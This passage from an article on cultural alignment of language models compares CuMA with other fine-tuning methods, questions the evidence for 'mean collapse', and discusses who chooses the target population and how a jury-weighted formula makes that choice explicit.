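| Original model | 32.4%, 0.397 | 31.7%, 0.385 |
| Profile in the prompt | 37.1%, 0.311 | 34.9%, 0.286 |
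| One adapter for everyone (LoRA) | 34.3%, 0.254 | 40.1%, 0.270 |
| Retraining all the weights | 45.3%, 0.221 | 45.5%, 0.223 |
| Adapters chosen without the profile (HydraLoRA) | 46.5%, 0.235 | 45.4%, 0.279 |
| CuMA | 50.5%, 0.187 | 50.6%, 0.188 |

CuMA did best on both measures while training only about 4% as many parameters as the original model has. With Qwen, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points on demographic profiles missing from the training data, compared with 9.1 points for HydraLoRA. Sun and colleagues call the performance "state-of-the-art" in the preprint's abstract but "competitive" in the conference abstract.

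Choosing adapters by demographic group explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed the profile from the router in Qwen, accuracy fell to 47.1%, but the distance rose only from 0.188 to 0.197. When they also removed a training penalty that keeps all the adapters in use, the distance rose to 0.266. The penalty seems to matter more than the profile for matching the spread of answers.

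The evidence for mean collapse is also mixed. The mathematical argument assumes a model that can represent only one cluster of answers, whereas a language model can assign 60% probability to one answer and 40% to its opposite. Sun and colleagues also cite entropy, which fell from about 1.38 in models with a single adapter to 1.17 in CuMA, roughly the difference between an even spread over four answers and one over three. They treat the drop as a sign that CuMA answers decisively in line with a culture's values, but more decisive answers aren't better when the group is divided. The distance from the human distribution is stronger evidence, as is the variety of CuMA's writing, where the share of distinct word pairs rose from about 0.45 to 0.52.

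CuMA needs demographic information that people may not want to share, as its developers acknowledge. It also infers people's values from the groups they belong to. A religious Egyptian father who wants his daughter to choose her own club could get advice meant for a more typical man of his age and faith. Using narrower groups reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Who sets the target

Every method that moves a model toward a culture needs a target. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can overlook subcultures and individual differences, and that treating the Inglehart-Welzel map as ground truth "fixes a partial view as the reference". Some methods remove disagreement even earlier. One filters out much of it within each group, so the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* classifies that approach as steering toward subgroups rather than matching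 the distribution of views within them.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of a model's answers with that of a population, which at least shows minority views. But someone has to choose the population, and it's unclear which one a general chatbot should match. A model that matches a population will also repeat its harmful opinions as often as people express them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to a range of reasonable answers, but someone then has to decide which answers are reasonable.

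*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that all three forms of pluralism take too little account of how societies organize and contest their values. It attributes the spread of opinion in a society partly to power and institutions, and adds that a system shouldn't act on every preference people express. On this view, a survey of what parents want from their children would be an incomplete guide to advising a daughter who disagrees with her father.

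Wedgwood and colleagues reply that their benchmark is descriptive. A higher score means that the model's answers moved closer to the survey, not that the majority view in the survey is right or that a model should adapt whenever a user mentions a country. This is a good defence of the measurement, but it doesn't cover a developer who tunes a model to raise the score, because matching the survey then becomes the goal.

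Another reply is to make the choice explicit. Sorensen and colleagues propose choosing a "jury" of people, estimating how much each would value an answer, and combining their ratings with a formula such as

w = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

Here n is the number of people, uᵢ is person i's rating, and γ sets how much the result depends on the people the answer serves worst. In the country split 60 to 40, suppose the majority rates one-sided advice at 1.0 and the minority rates it at 0.1, while everyone rates balanced advice at 0.6. With γ at 0, the formula is a simple average, and one-sided advice scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.60. As γ approaches 1, the formula becomes a geometric mean, and balanced advice scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.40. The formula doesn't determine which γ is right, but it makes the developer's choice explicit, whereas a vector tuned to a national average hides that choice.

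The choice of target also matters because people can misuse the tools. Dang and colleagues warn that an intervention used to move a model toward a group's values can also move it away from them, or make a minority view the model's dominant answer. Changing the sign or strength of a steering vector may be enough to do this. They released their vectors for research only and advise against deployment without human oversight. Hidden prompts and further training can be misused in the same way, so avoiding steering wouldn't remove the risk.

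An unedited model's default answers already favour some societies, so developers can't avoid choosing whose values a model reflects. But they can say which population they used, publish results for minorities as well as averages, and let users change the setting.
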